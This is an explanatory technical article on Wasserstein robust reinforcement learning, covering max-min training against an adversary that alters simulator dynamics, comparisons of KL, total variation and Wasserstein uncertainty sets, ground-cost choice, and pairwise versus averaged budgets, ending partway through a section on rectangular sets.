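# Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning: training a policy against an adversary who chooses the dynamics

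## The problem: a policy trained on one model and used on another

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers who use it for robots and other machines usually train the program in a simulator, because training on the real machine is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. No simulator matches the real machine exactly. Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning prepares the program for this mismatch by training it against an imaginary opponent, which changes how the simulated machine behaves in order to make the program do badly. The Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, limits how large those changes may be.

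### A pole on a cart

We can introduce the terms with a small textbook problem. A cart runs along a rail and carries a pole on a hinge. The pole falls over unless a controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart left or right.

The *state* s is everything about the system that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The *action* a is the push. The *dynamics*, or transition model, is the rule P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability distribution of the next state s' after action a in state s. In a simulator without noise, this distribution assigns probability 1 to a single next state. After each step the controller, called the *agent*, receives a reward, say 1 if the pole is still up. Its *policy* π is its rule for choosing an action in each state. If the policy is a neural network, θ denotes the network's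 parameters.

States, actions, dynamics, rewards and a distribution of starting states together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the system got there. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy by its expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

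where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of a reward now.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the second argument of R at some *reference dynamics* P₀, usually the simulator at its default settings, and looks for the policy that maximises R(π, P₀). Suppose the simulator assumes one pole length and the real pole has another. A short pole falls faster than a long one, and the same push on the cart tips it further. The policy that maximised R(π, P₀) now earns R(π, P) for a different P, and its training did not take that value into account.

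The harm from using a policy on a different model varies widely. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on pole lengths from 0.3 to 3. Two standard training methods, TRPO and PPO, produced policies that kept a return of 1,000 over a broad range of lengths, while a third, DDPG, produced one that failed after minor changes. So a wrong pole length does not always make a policy fail. In an older and harder test, Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* had controllers learn to swing a hanging pendulum upright with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then changed these to 3 kg and 0.3. The standard controller could no longer do the task, but one that had trained against a disturbance could. With the original pendulum, though, the standard controller needed fewer swings. The test covered only one pendulum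 and one pair of settings, but this trade-off between robustness and performance on the original model is typical.

### The objective as a game

A two-player *zero-sum game* has a single payoff, which one player tries to raise and the other to lower, so that whatever one gains the other loses. Robust reinforcement learning takes R(π, P) as the payoff. The agent chooses the policy. An *adversary* chooses the dynamics from an *uncertainty set* U, the collection of models that the designer wants to guard against. The objective is

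max over π of ( min over P in U of R(π, P) ).

For each policy, the inner minimum finds the model in U under which that policy does worst. The outer maximum then selects the policy whose worst case is best. If the real dynamics lie in U, that policy's expected return on the real system is at least the value of this expression, but there is no guarantee if they lie outside U.

A more familiar remedy is *domain randomisation*, which draws the dynamics at random from a chosen range during training and aims for good average performance. Suppose one policy earns 900 on nine of ten pole lengths and 0 on the tenth, while another earns 700 on all ten. The first is better under domain randomisation because it averages 810, but the second is better under the max-min objective because its worst case is 700. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) note in *RRLS*, a set of benchmark tasks for robust methods,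 that domain randomisation has worked convincingly in applications. Someone who can tolerate an occasional failure may reasonably prefer it.

The order of moves matters too. In the max-min objective, the adversary sees the agent's policy before choosing the dynamics. Grand-Clément gives an example with three states. From the starting state, one action leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The adversary decides, once and for all, which action leads where. An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing, because the adversary sends that action to the bad state. An agent that tosses a fair coin every time reaches the good state half the time, whatever the adversary chose. Its return is ½·γ/(1−γ²), or 2.37 if γ = 0.9, and no policy without memory does better in the worst case.

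A policy with memory does much better, with a return of 4.29 out of a possible 4.74. It tosses the coin once to choose an action, sees which state follows, and from then on takes whichever action leads to the good state. The max-min objective therefore favours hedging and, where the adversary must stick to one model, also favours finding out which model that is. Similarly, a cart controller with memory could work out the pole's length from its first few pushes.

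### Why the adversary needs a limit

Suppose that U contains every conceivable dynamics. For any policy, the adversary can then choose a model in which the pole lies flat one step later, whatever the state and the push. A superb controller earns the same return as one that never moves the cart. The inner minimum is therefore the same for every π, so every policy attains the outer maximum, and solving the problem doesn't help us choose between them.

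Abdullah and colleagues call the unrestricted problem "ill-defined" and say that a search over arbitrary dynamics can only produce a "non-performing system". "Ill-defined" is a little too strong for small problems. Grand-Clément proves that, with finitely many states and actions, a worst-case model exists for every policy whenever U is compact. The set of all possible transition tables is compact, so the unrestricted problem does have a solution in this case, though a worthless one.

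At the other extreme, U contains only P₀ and the game reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The designer must choose how large to make U between these extremes. A set that is too small may leave out the real machine, while one that is too large makes the agent guard against models that will never occur and perform worse on the ones that will.

The shape of the set U matters as well as its size. Even when U is convex and compact, deciding whether the worst-case return of one fixed policy falls below a given threshold can be NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Grand-Clément shows this with a reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to its start. A useful limit on the adversary has to include the plausible models and keep the worst of them feasible to compute.

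### Earlier adversaries

Control engineers met this problem first. In H-infinity control, the designer looks for a controller that keeps the effect of any disturbance on the system's error below a chosen multiple of the disturbance's size. An error in the model creates a gap between the predicted state and the actual one, which the engineer can treat as if an outside disturbance had caused it. Treating the gap as random noise would be a mistake, because a simulator with the wrong pole length is wrong in the same direction every time the same situation recurs.

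Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in a 2000 conference paper and a 2005 journal article. An "actor" chooses the control input, a "disturber" chooses a disturbance w, and the reward at each moment becomes r + c²|w|². The disturber minimises the total reward, so the added term penalises it for large disturbances. If c is too small, no suitable policy exists, the same problem as with an unlimited adversary. On a linearised pendulum, the learned policy came close to the exact solution given by H-infinity theory.

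Operations researchers came to this problem through statistics. They typically estimate the dynamics from past data, as a table of probabilities, and the best policy for that table can do badly if the estimate is slightly off. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002, published in a journal in 2005) gives each state-action pair its own set of possible next-state distributions and values a policy by its lowest expected reward over them. Iyengar traces earlier attempts back to Satia and Lave in 1973 and adds a condition they had overlooked. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not restrict its choice at any other. A step-by-step recursion can then compute the worst case. Iyengar also warns that rectangularity is not always a sensible assumption about the adversary. In the cart example, a rectangular adversary may give the pole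 one length while it leans left and another while it leans right.

Nilim and El Ghaoui worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They distinguish a "nature" that fixes the transition probabilities once from one that may change them at every step. Over a finite number of steps, the fixed version seemed hard to solve, so they solved the changing version, which is at least as pessimistic. In the changing version, it makes no difference whether the policy or nature moves first. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the two versions have the same value. The robust calculation takes little more computation than the ordinary one, but it requires a finite table of states, so it does not apply to a cart whose position can be any real number.

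Work with neural networks avoided the table by giving the adversary something simpler to control. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the control engineers' observation that a change in the dynamics can be treated as an extra force. Extra friction, for instance, is equivalent to extra forces at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. Their method, RARL, trains the adversary as a second neural network whose reward is the negative of the agent's. On the pendulum task, the agent applies a one-dimensional force to the cart, and the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the centre of the pendulum. Each network learns in turn while the other stays fixed. RARL caps the adversary's force because an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent success.

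*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that when RARL trains the agent and the adversary in turns, the adversary can converge faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The paper keeps the force-applying adversary but tries to regulate it through the training objective. It also describes the older H-infinity games as intractable beyond low-dimensional systems.

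*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary tamper with the agent's actions. In the probabilistic version, PR-MDP, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove. In the noisy version, NR-MDP, the machine always carries out a blend of the two, (1−α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. This resembles a steady interfering force.

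### Choosing the dynamics themselves

All these methods fit one template. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) write it as a maximum over policies of a minimum over some uncertain part of the problem, which may be the agent's observations, its actions, the rewards or the dynamics. The methods differ in which part the adversary controls and in the limit on that control.

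| Approach | What the adversary may change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and disturber (2000, 2005) | A disturbance added to the system's input | A price on the squared size of the disturbance |
| Robust Markov decision processes (2005) | The next-state distribution for each state and action | A given set of distributions |
| RARL (2017) | Forces at chosen points on the body | The largest force allowed |
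| PR-MDP (2019) | The action, by replacing it | The probability α of replacement |
| NR-MDP (2019) | The action, by blending in another | The weight α of the other action |
| WR2L (2019) | The physical settings of the simulator | A Wasserstein distance from the reference dynamics |

An adversary that interferes with actions changes the dynamics indirectly. Tessler and colleagues prove that PR-MDP is a special case of a robust Markov decision process, whose uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the original dynamics with those same dynamics under some other policy. On the cart, this adversary can produce only next states that some push on the original pole could also produce. A longer pole generally moves to states that no push on the original pole would reach in one step.

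Forces come closer, since a suitable force could in principle imitate a longer pole. But a longer pole responds differently to each push, so the imitating force would have to depend on the agent's push, and in RARL both players act at the same time. The adversary can learn to predict the push, but a cap on force still does not translate into a range of pole lengths, and the engineer is unsure about the length. Pinto and colleagues mention that an adversary could change friction or mass directly, but in their experiments it only applies forces.

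WR2L, a method by Abdullah and colleagues, lets an adversary choose physical settings such as the length of the pole, the density of a robot's torso or the friction of the ground. The Wasserstein distance between the resulting dynamics and the reference dynamics must stay within a limit on average. WR2L needs no table of probabilities, only a simulator with adjustable settings, so it applies to machines with continuous states and actions, which the exact methods of 2005 could not handle.

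## Choosing how to measure the gap between two models

To limit the adversary, the designer must measure how far a model is from the reference dynamics. A model gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, so the first step is to measure the gap between two distributions. For a fixed state and action, let P₀ be the reference distribution and P the adversary's proposed replacement.

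### Moving probability from one place to another

Suppose the cart simulator is slightly noisy. After a certain push, the pole leans at 0° or 1°, with probability 0.5 each. Under a rival model, it leans at 0° with probability 0.2, at 1° with probability 0.5 and at 3° with probability 0.3. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving probability from angle to angle, and this table records one way to do it:

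| | To 0° | To 1° | To 3° | Total (P₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0° | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| From 1° | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total (P) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The row totals give P₀ and the column totals give P. Such a table is called a *coupling*, a joint distribution whose marginals are P₀ and P.

The *ground cost* is the cost of moving one unit of probability from one state to another. Here we use the distance in degrees. The coupling in the table moves 0.3 of the probability by one degree and another 0.3 by two degrees, so its total cost is 0.9. If we instead split each row in the proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total cost is 1.1. The lowest total cost of any coupling is 0.9, and this minimum is the Wasserstein distance W1.

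W2 uses the squared distance as the ground cost and takes the square root of the total. The plan in the table then has a total of 0.3×1 + 0.3×4 = 1.5, again the lowest possible, so W2 is about 1.22. Squaring changes which plans are best because it penalizes one long move more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. For example, leaving everything at 1° in place and moving 0.3 straight from 0° to 3° has the same W1 cost of 0.9, but its squared cost is 2.7.

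In general, if d(x, y) is the distance between two states and p is at least 1,

W_p(P₀, P) = ( inf over couplings of E[ d(X, Y)^p ] )^(1/p)

where X has distribution P₀, Y has distribution P, and "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is simply the minimum when some coupling attains it. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the distributions to two piles of sand and a coupling to an instruction for reshaping one into the other. They also show that W_p never falls as p rises, so W1 is never larger than W2.

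This definition covers discrete distributions, continuous distributions and mixtures of the two. If P₀ is a point mass at 0 and P is uniform between 0 and 1, the only coupling spreads all the mass evenly over that interval, so W1 is the average distance, 0.5. Such cases arise naturally with robots, since a foot may stop at one exact spot or slip and end up anywhere in a range. Abdullah and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance partly because it can handle all these kinds of distribution.

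Wasserstein distances can still be hard to compute. Kuhn and colleagues report that finding W2 between a continuous distribution and a discrete one is #P-hard, even if the discrete one has only two points. (#P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.) But some of the most useful cases are easy. Between two point masses, every W_p is the distance between the points. Between two normal distributions on a line, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, W2 squared is (m₁−m₂)² + (σ₁−σ₂)².

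### Measuring a small error in a deterministic simulator

Two other measures are common in robust reinforcement learning. The *total variation* distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to the same event. The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(P‖P₀), is the average of log(P(x)/P₀(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. It is infinite if some event has positive probability under P but zero probability under P₀.

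Many physics simulators have no noise, so each distribution of the next state is a point mass. Suppose a simulator predicts that the next state is 0, but the real machine moves to 0.1. Suppose also that a much worse simulator misses by 10.

| Point masses at | KL (either order) | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | infinite | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 10 | infinite | 1 | 10 |

Only W1 distinguishes the good simulator from the bad one. The same problem also arises when outcomes are random rather than single points. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) considers a system that adds or subtracts a constant c₁ at random and a model of it that adds or subtracts c₂. KL is infinite unless the constants are equal, and total variation is 1 whenever the two sets of possible outcomes do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁−c₂|.

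*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact formulas for the worst expected value within a KL, total variation or W1 limit. We can see the effect on the adversary by applying them to a point mass. In this example, the next state is a position between 0 and 10, and its value is 100 at position 0 and falls by 10 with each unit of distance from there. The simulator always puts the next state at 0, and each adversary has a budget of 0.1.

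| Limit of 0.1 on | Worst expected value | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖P₀) | 100 | Nothing |
| Total variation | 90 | Sends probability 0.1 to position 10 |
| W1 | 99 | Shifts everything to 0.1, or sends probability 0.01 to position 10 |
| W2 | 99 | Shifts everything to 0.1 |

Huang and colleagues warn that equal budgets under different measures may not describe comparable changes, so we shouldn't conclude that total variation is ten times harsher than W1. The last column is more informative. The KL adversary can't change the dynamics at any budget, because it may choose only the simulator's own distribution. The total variation adversary always moves probability to the worst state, however far away that is, and cannot represent a small, steady error.

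The W1 adversary can do either, since W1 measures mass times distance. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this matches how models go wrong in practice, because a model may be slightly biased all the time or wildly wrong on rare occasions, but one that is often wildly wrong is useless. Under W2, a rare large error uses much more of the budget. With the same budget of 0.1, the adversary could move only 0.0001 of the probability to position 10, which would lower the value by 0.01.

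Adding noise to the simulator can make the KL divergence finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. If both models have Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a shift of 0.1 between them gives a KL divergence of 0.01/(2σ²), which is 0.5 for σ = 0.1 and 50 for σ = 0.01. W2 is 0.1 in both cases. The dependence on σ makes sense if the real machine is noisy and the engineer has measured the noise, because KL then reflects how easily one could tell the two models apart from data. But if the noise is there only to make KL finite, the designer's arbitrary choice of σ determines how far the adversary can change the dynamics.

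Adding noise also doesn't help with disasters that the reference rules out altogether. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives a five-state numerical example in which a disaster has zero probability under P₀ and the loss it causes is raised from 50 to 1,000. The worst expected loss within the KL limit did not change, and it would not have risen under any KL limit, however loose. Within the W1 limit, it rose by 807.5. The adversary must have put roughly 85% of the probability on the disaster, so the W1 limit was very loose.

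### How much symmetry matters

Abdullah and colleagues list symmetry first among the advantages of the Wasserstein distance. KL divergence is not symmetric. For the normal distributions N(0,1) and N(0,4), where the second number is the variance, KL(N(0,1)‖N(0,4)) is about 0.32, while KL(N(0,4)‖N(0,1)) is about 0.81. The W2 distance between them is 1 in either direction.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence determines which models the adversary can choose. Suppose the reference model P₀ is N(0,1) and the divergence can be at most 0.5. If P₀ is the second argument, as is usual, doubling the standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.81, which exceeds the limit, while halving it gives only 0.32. If P₀ is the first argument, these values swap, so the adversary can double the standard deviation but not halve it. A designer who worries that the real machine is more erratic than the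 simulator would prefer to put P₀ first.

The two orders also treat impossible outcomes differently. When P₀ is second, the adversary can remove outcomes if its budget is large enough, but it can never add one that has zero probability under P₀. When P₀ is first, it can add any outcome but must leave some probability on every outcome that is possible under P₀. If P₀ is a deterministic simulator, a budget of r then lets the adversary send probability 1−e^(−r) to any state, which is 0.095 for r = 0.1. This is almost the total variation adversary, and it still cannot replace the next state with a slightly different one.

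So with KL the designer has to pick an order, and can pick badly. I don't think this means an uncertainty set needs a symmetric measure. The reference stays at the centre of the set and the adversary always moves away from it, so the gap is only measured in one direction. Strong duality, the main mathematical tool, doesn't need symmetry either. It turns the adversary's search over distributions into a much simpler problem, and it holds for a broad class of ground costs. Kuhn and colleagues require only that the cost is never negative, is zero from any point to itself, and is lower semicontinuous, which is a mild continuity condition.

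Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, make use of this freedom. Their adversary changes the next state, and they price the change as a percentage. If the current state is s, the simulator's next state is ŝ' and the adversary's is s', the cost is

(1/n) Σᵢ ( (s'ᵢ − sᵢ)/(ŝ'ᵢ − sᵢ) − 1 )²

over the n coordinates. Suppose there is one coordinate and the simulator moves it by 1. Making it move by 2 costs (2−1)² = 1. If the simulator moves it by 2, making it move by 1 costs (½−1)² = 0.25. The cost is not symmetric and is not a metric, yet Queeney and colleagues prove their main result with it and train working controllers.

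An asymmetric cost function can encode knowledge about how the dynamics may change. For example, an engineer who knows that friction only increases as bearings wear could assign a higher cost to next states that are faster than the model predicts than to ones that are slower.

Symmetry helps a little in proofs. Asadi and colleagues bound how much a model can underestimate a state's value, then use symmetry to bound the overestimate without a separate proof.

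### Adding up errors

The triangle inequality is more valuable. If a distance satisfies it, the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose an engineer estimates the dynamics from test runs, with an error of at most 0.03 in W1, and then builds a simulator within 0.05 of the estimate. The simulator is then within 0.08 of the real machine, so a ball of radius 0.08 around the simulator contains the machine's true dynamics.

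The KL divergence between two models can exceed the sum of the divergences when going through a third. For three bell curves with variance 1, centred at 0, 1 and 2, the KL divergence is 0.5 between neighbours but 2 between the outer two, twice the sum of the steps. The W2 distances are 1, 1 and 2, which add up exactly. Squared W2 has the same problem as KL, with values of 1, 1 and 4, so a designer whose budget limits squared W2 must take square roots before adding errors. The percentage measure of Queeney and colleagues also has this problem. Raising a movement from 1 to 2 has a value of 1 and raising it from 2 to 3 has a value of 0.25, but going from 1 to 3 directly has a value of 4.

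Errors also accumulate over time, and here the triangle inequality gives a precise result. Asadi and colleagues consider a model whose distribution of the next state is within Δ of the truth, in W1, for every state and action. Let K be a number such that two states one unit apart lead to next-state distributions at most K apart, after the same action. For a fixed sequence of n actions, the model's prediction is then off by at most

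Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

The proof uses an intermediate prediction that follows the real system for n−1 steps and the model for the last one. This prediction differs from the truth by at most Δ, because only one step uses the model. It differs from the model's own prediction by at most K times the error after n−1 steps. By the triangle inequality, the model's error after n steps is at most the total of these two bounds, and repeating the argument for the earlier steps gives the sum.

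With Δ = 0.1 and ten steps, the bound is 1 if K = 1, about 1.59 if K = 1.1, and just under 0.2 if K = 0.5. When a pole is close to tipping over, small differences in its angle grow, so K is above 1 and even a model that is accurate over one step soon predicts poorly.

*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) uses the W1 gap between two models to bound the harm from planning with an approximate one. It also defines a second discrepancy, based on one particular function of the state, which gives a tighter bound and is better suited to statistical analysis. W1 is easier to interpret and, according to the paper, often sufficient in practice.

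### Choosing the ground cost

The Wasserstein distance between two models depends on a distance between states, called the ground cost, which someone has to choose. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality implies that if the value of a state changes by at most L per unit of this distance, then moving the next-state distribution by ε in W1 changes its expected value by at most Lε. The limit on the adversary therefore limits the harm only to the extent that states close together have similar values, so a good ground cost should have this property.

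Units are the easiest thing to get wrong, and changing them changes the trained policy even though the cart stays the same. Suppose the cart can be a metre out of place without much harm, but a pole leaning by 0.2 radians can't be saved. If we record position in metres and angle in radians and use Euclidean distance, a harmless shift of 0.2 metres counts as much as the fatal lean. If we record position in centimetres, the shift counts as 20 and the lean still counts as 0.2, so the adversary will topple the pole every time. If we go back to metres and record the angle in degrees, the lean counts as about 11.5, and an adversary with a budget of 1 can hardly move the pole.

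In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) advise normalising mixed units before combining them, so that no coordinate dominates. A simple way is to divide each coordinate by its typical range, but this can mislead if a quantity varies widely and the simulator predicts it very well. If the engineer has some idea of the simulator's errors, it seems better to divide each coordinate by its expected error, so that a distance of 1 represents a typical error.

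Queeney and colleagues measure the gap as a percentage of the change the simulator predicts in each coordinate, so the units cancel. But if the simulator predicts no change in a coordinate, any change the adversary makes to it is divided by zero, and the gap becomes infinite. The adversary therefore cannot disturb a pole that the simulator predicts will stay still, although a gust of wind could.

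Angles need care because they wrap round. A pendulum at 359° is 2° away from one at 1°, but subtracting the angles gives 358°. If the gap were measured that way, the adversary could barely nudge the pendulum past 0°, a restriction with no physical basis. Measuring the shorter way round the circle fixes this, as does replacing the angle with its sine and cosine.

Choosing a distance between states is harder when the states are images. Suppose a robot's state is a black-and-white camera picture, and the distance between two pictures is the number of pixels that differ. Shifting a vertical line, 80 pixels tall and one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes 160 pixels but matters very little. Erasing a five-by-five-pixel obstacle changes at most 25 pixels and could cause a crash. The harmful change therefore counts as smaller than the harmless one, which is the opposite of what the designer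 wants.

The usual answer is to measure distance between features learned by a neural network. Some methods in the survey by Zhu and colleagues learn features in which the distance between two states estimates the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This is closer to what matters for control, but the designer has to rely on the network. If it has not learned to represent an obstacle, the adversary can erase that obstacle without increasing the measured distance.

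### When KL or total variation is the better choice

The Wasserstein distance has no advantage when distances between states are meaningless. If the states are categories in a customer database, someone would have to invent a ground cost for moving probability from one category to another, and the results would depend on that choice. KL needs no ground cost and does not depend on the units. Zhu and colleagues likewise think that the geometry mostly adds overhead when the ground cost captures nothing relevant to the task, and that KL is often informative enough, and takes less computation, when the distributions already overlap well.

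KL also has the stronger statistical case when the main worry is a shortage of data. Suppose a machine has run 100 times without a breakdown, so that P₀ gives breakdowns zero probability. If the true rate were 3%, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time, so a careful designer would want to include that rate. A KL budget of about 0.03 includes it if P₀ is the first argument, but if P₀ is the second, the set contains no model in which the machine ever breaks down. For discrete outcomes, a set with P₀ as the first argument contains all the distributions under which the observed data have at least a chosen likelihood. Kuhn and colleagues also report that, as the data grow, sets of this kind give the least conservative upper confidence bounds on expected loss.

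That second ordering is useful when the reference model's list of possible outcomes is right and only the probabilities are in doubt. In a dice game, the adversary may load the dice but should not be able to roll a seven with a single die. A Wasserstein adversary could put a cart slightly inside a wall with only a small change in Wasserstein distance, unless the designer excludes such states.

Some proofs are also simpler when the adversary can't change which outcomes are possible. Under KL, with a small enough budget, every outcome that was possible under the reference model remains possible and no new one appears. Wasserstein and total variation adversaries can give probability to outcomes that are impossible under the reference model, so *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs one argument for KL sets and another for Wasserstein and total variation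 sets.

KL also has a computational advantage. In the formulas of Huang and colleagues, the KL worst case needs only the values of next states drawn from the reference, while the W1 worst case needs a search through the whole state space, for every draw, to find the best place to move it. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives tighter upper and lower bounds on how many samples learning requires with KL sets. The paper calls problems with different uncertainty sets "fundamentally different", so its bounds may not carry over to Wasserstein balls.

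Total variation suits rare faults with unknown effects. If an engineer knows that a sensor fails at most once in a thousand steps, but doesn't know what happens when it does, a total variation limit of 0.001 describes the situation well. Total variation is a special case of optimal transport in which every move has a ground cost of 1, however long it is.

A designer who can't decide can cover both kinds of error with one large Wasserstein ball if the state space is bounded. Ganguly and Křetínský show that if no two states are more than D apart, every distribution within a KL budget of r lies within a W1 distance of D√(r/2). But for positions between 0 and 10 and a KL budget of 0.1, that distance is 2.24. An adversary allowed that distance could shift the cart by more than a fifth of the range at every step, and few policies would perform well against it.

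## Drawing the ball: what the adversary is allowed to do

A *Wasserstein ball* contains all the dynamics whose Wasserstein distance from the reference dynamics P₀ is within a budget ε. The adversary picks one model from this ball. The harm it can do depends on the size of ε and on three other choices the designer makes: whether ε limits W1, W2 or W2 squared, whether each state-action pair gets its own budget or all pairs share one, and whether the adversary must keep to a single model.

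### What a budget buys

In WR2L, the budget limits W2 squared. Moving a fraction m of the probability over a distance d then uses up m·d², whereas it would use up m·d if the budget limited W1. The same figure of 0.01 therefore allows very different moves:

| Share of outcomes moved | Distance if W2² ≤ 0.01 | Distance if W1 ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
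| 0.01% | 10 | 100 |

Abdullah and colleagues base their argument on mass times distance, which fits W1, but they limit mass times squared distance, so doubling a steady shift takes four times the budget. The budgets in their experiments vary sixfold, from 0.005 to 0.03, but the steady shifts these permit range only from about 0.07 to 0.17.

The adversary's best use of the budget depends on how the value of a state changes with distance. Suppose the value falls by L for each unit of distance. Moving a fraction m of the probability a distance d then lowers the expected value by L·m·d, which equals 0.1·L·√m when m·d² is fixed at 0.01. This is largest at m = 1, so the adversary does best by shifting every outcome slightly.

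Now suppose small shifts do no harm, but the pole falls if the next state lands 0.5 away from the prediction. The adversary then sends 4% of outcomes that far, which uses the whole budget, since 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01. A 4% risk at every step leaves less than a 2% chance of surviving 100 steps. A designer who chose the budget with a steady error of 0.1 in mind may not have meant to allow this.

WR2L's adversary has less freedom than the table suggests because it chooses the simulator's physical settings rather than the distributions directly. In a simulator without noise, it can move the single next state but can't send 1% of the probability elsewhere. It can still make rare, large errors if all the state-action pairs share one budget.

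### A limit at every pair or a limit on the average

The stricter rule gives every state-action pair its own limit:

W2²( P(·|s,a), P₀(·|s,a) ) ≤ ε for every s and a.

Zhu and colleagues treat a pairwise ball of this kind as the standard one, with the limit on W_p itself. Abdullah and colleagues also start from the pairwise rule, but a robot with continuous states has infinitely many pairs, and so infinitely many limits to check. They replace them with one limit on the average:

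E[ W2²( P(·|s,a), P₀(·|s,a) ) ] ≤ ε, averaged over a pool of pairs (s,a).

To fill the pool, they run the reference simulator with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and collect every state-action pair it visits.

Any model that satisfies the pairwise rule also satisfies the average one, so for the same ε the average rule gives the larger ball. The extra models have large errors in a few places. If a group of pairs makes up a fraction q of the pool and the model agrees with the reference everywhere else, the next states in that group can shift by up to √(ε/q). With ε = 0.01, a pair that makes up 1% of the pool can shift by 1, ten times as far as the pairwise rule allows, and a pair that makes up 0.01% can shift by 10. A pair that never appears in the pool doesn't affect the average, so there is no limit on how far it can shift.

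This is a weakness because a random policy and a trained one visit different states. Random pushes soon drop the pole, and random torques soon topple a walking robot. The pool will therefore contain many falls but few, if any, states from the fast, steady run that a well-trained policy produces.

WR2L's adversary can't exploit the weakness freely, because it controls at most 21 settings in the experiments and most of them affect many pairs at once. But a setting that has little effect on pairs in the pool can have a large effect on pairs outside it. Suppose the adversary changes a joint's damping, and the resulting shift is proportional to the joint's speed. If the random policy moves the joint at a speed of 0.5, the adversary can raise the damping until the shift at that speed is 0.1, which uses the whole budget. A trained policy that moves the joint at a speed of 5 then faces a shift of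 1.

In their survey, Zhu and colleagues give a different formula for WR2L, which averages over the pairs that the current policy visits under the adversary's own model. Abdullah and colleagues mention that the distribution of pairs depends on the policy and the model, but they then fix the policy to the random one and the model to the reference. The survey's formula therefore describes a different design.

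The survey's design fixes the problem in the damping example, because the fast movements now count in full and the adversary can shift them by only 0.1. But it allows a much larger shift if the episode continues after the pole falls. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The adversary can topple the pole at the first step and then copy the reference exactly for the other 999, while the pole lies flat. The altered step is 0.1% of the visits, so the adversary can shift the state by √10, or about 3.2, at that step. If the episode ends when the pole falls, the altered step is the whole episode and the shift can't exceed 0.1, which is about thirty times smaller.

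This design also makes the uncertainty set depend on the policy, whereas the max-min objective is supposed to compare policies by their worst case over one set U. A policy may then score better just because it visits states where changes to the dynamics use up the budget quickly. The design also takes more computation, because the designer has to re-estimate the average for every new policy and model, while WR2L needs only one pool of samples, collected before training.

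I think a compromise would be better than either design. Abdullah and colleagues point out that any policy can supply the pairs, so a designer could first train an ordinary policy on P₀, then fill the pool with pairs from both that policy and the random one. The set would stay the same throughout training, and the states reached in a good run would count towards the budget. A separate cap on the largest shift in the pool would stop the adversary from concentrating the whole budget on a few pairs.

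### Rectangular sets and their price

Iyengar's rectangularity condition requires that the adversary's choice at one state-action pair not restrict its choices at others. The pairwise ball meets this condition if the adversary may pick any distribution within the limit at each pair. The average ball does not, because a larger change at one pair leaves less room for change at others. Rectangularity also fails, even under the pairwise rule, when the adversary chooses physical settings such as pole length, because a single pole length determines the next state at every pair.

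The set of models is rectangular if, for any two models in it, it also contains every model that follows one of them at some state-action pairs and the other at the rest.

The patchworks can greatly reduce the agent's reward. For example, in a game with one step and two actions, model A gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and model B reverses these rewards.

| | Model A | Model B | Patchwork (action 1 from B, action 2 from A) |
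|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | ½ | ½ | 0 |

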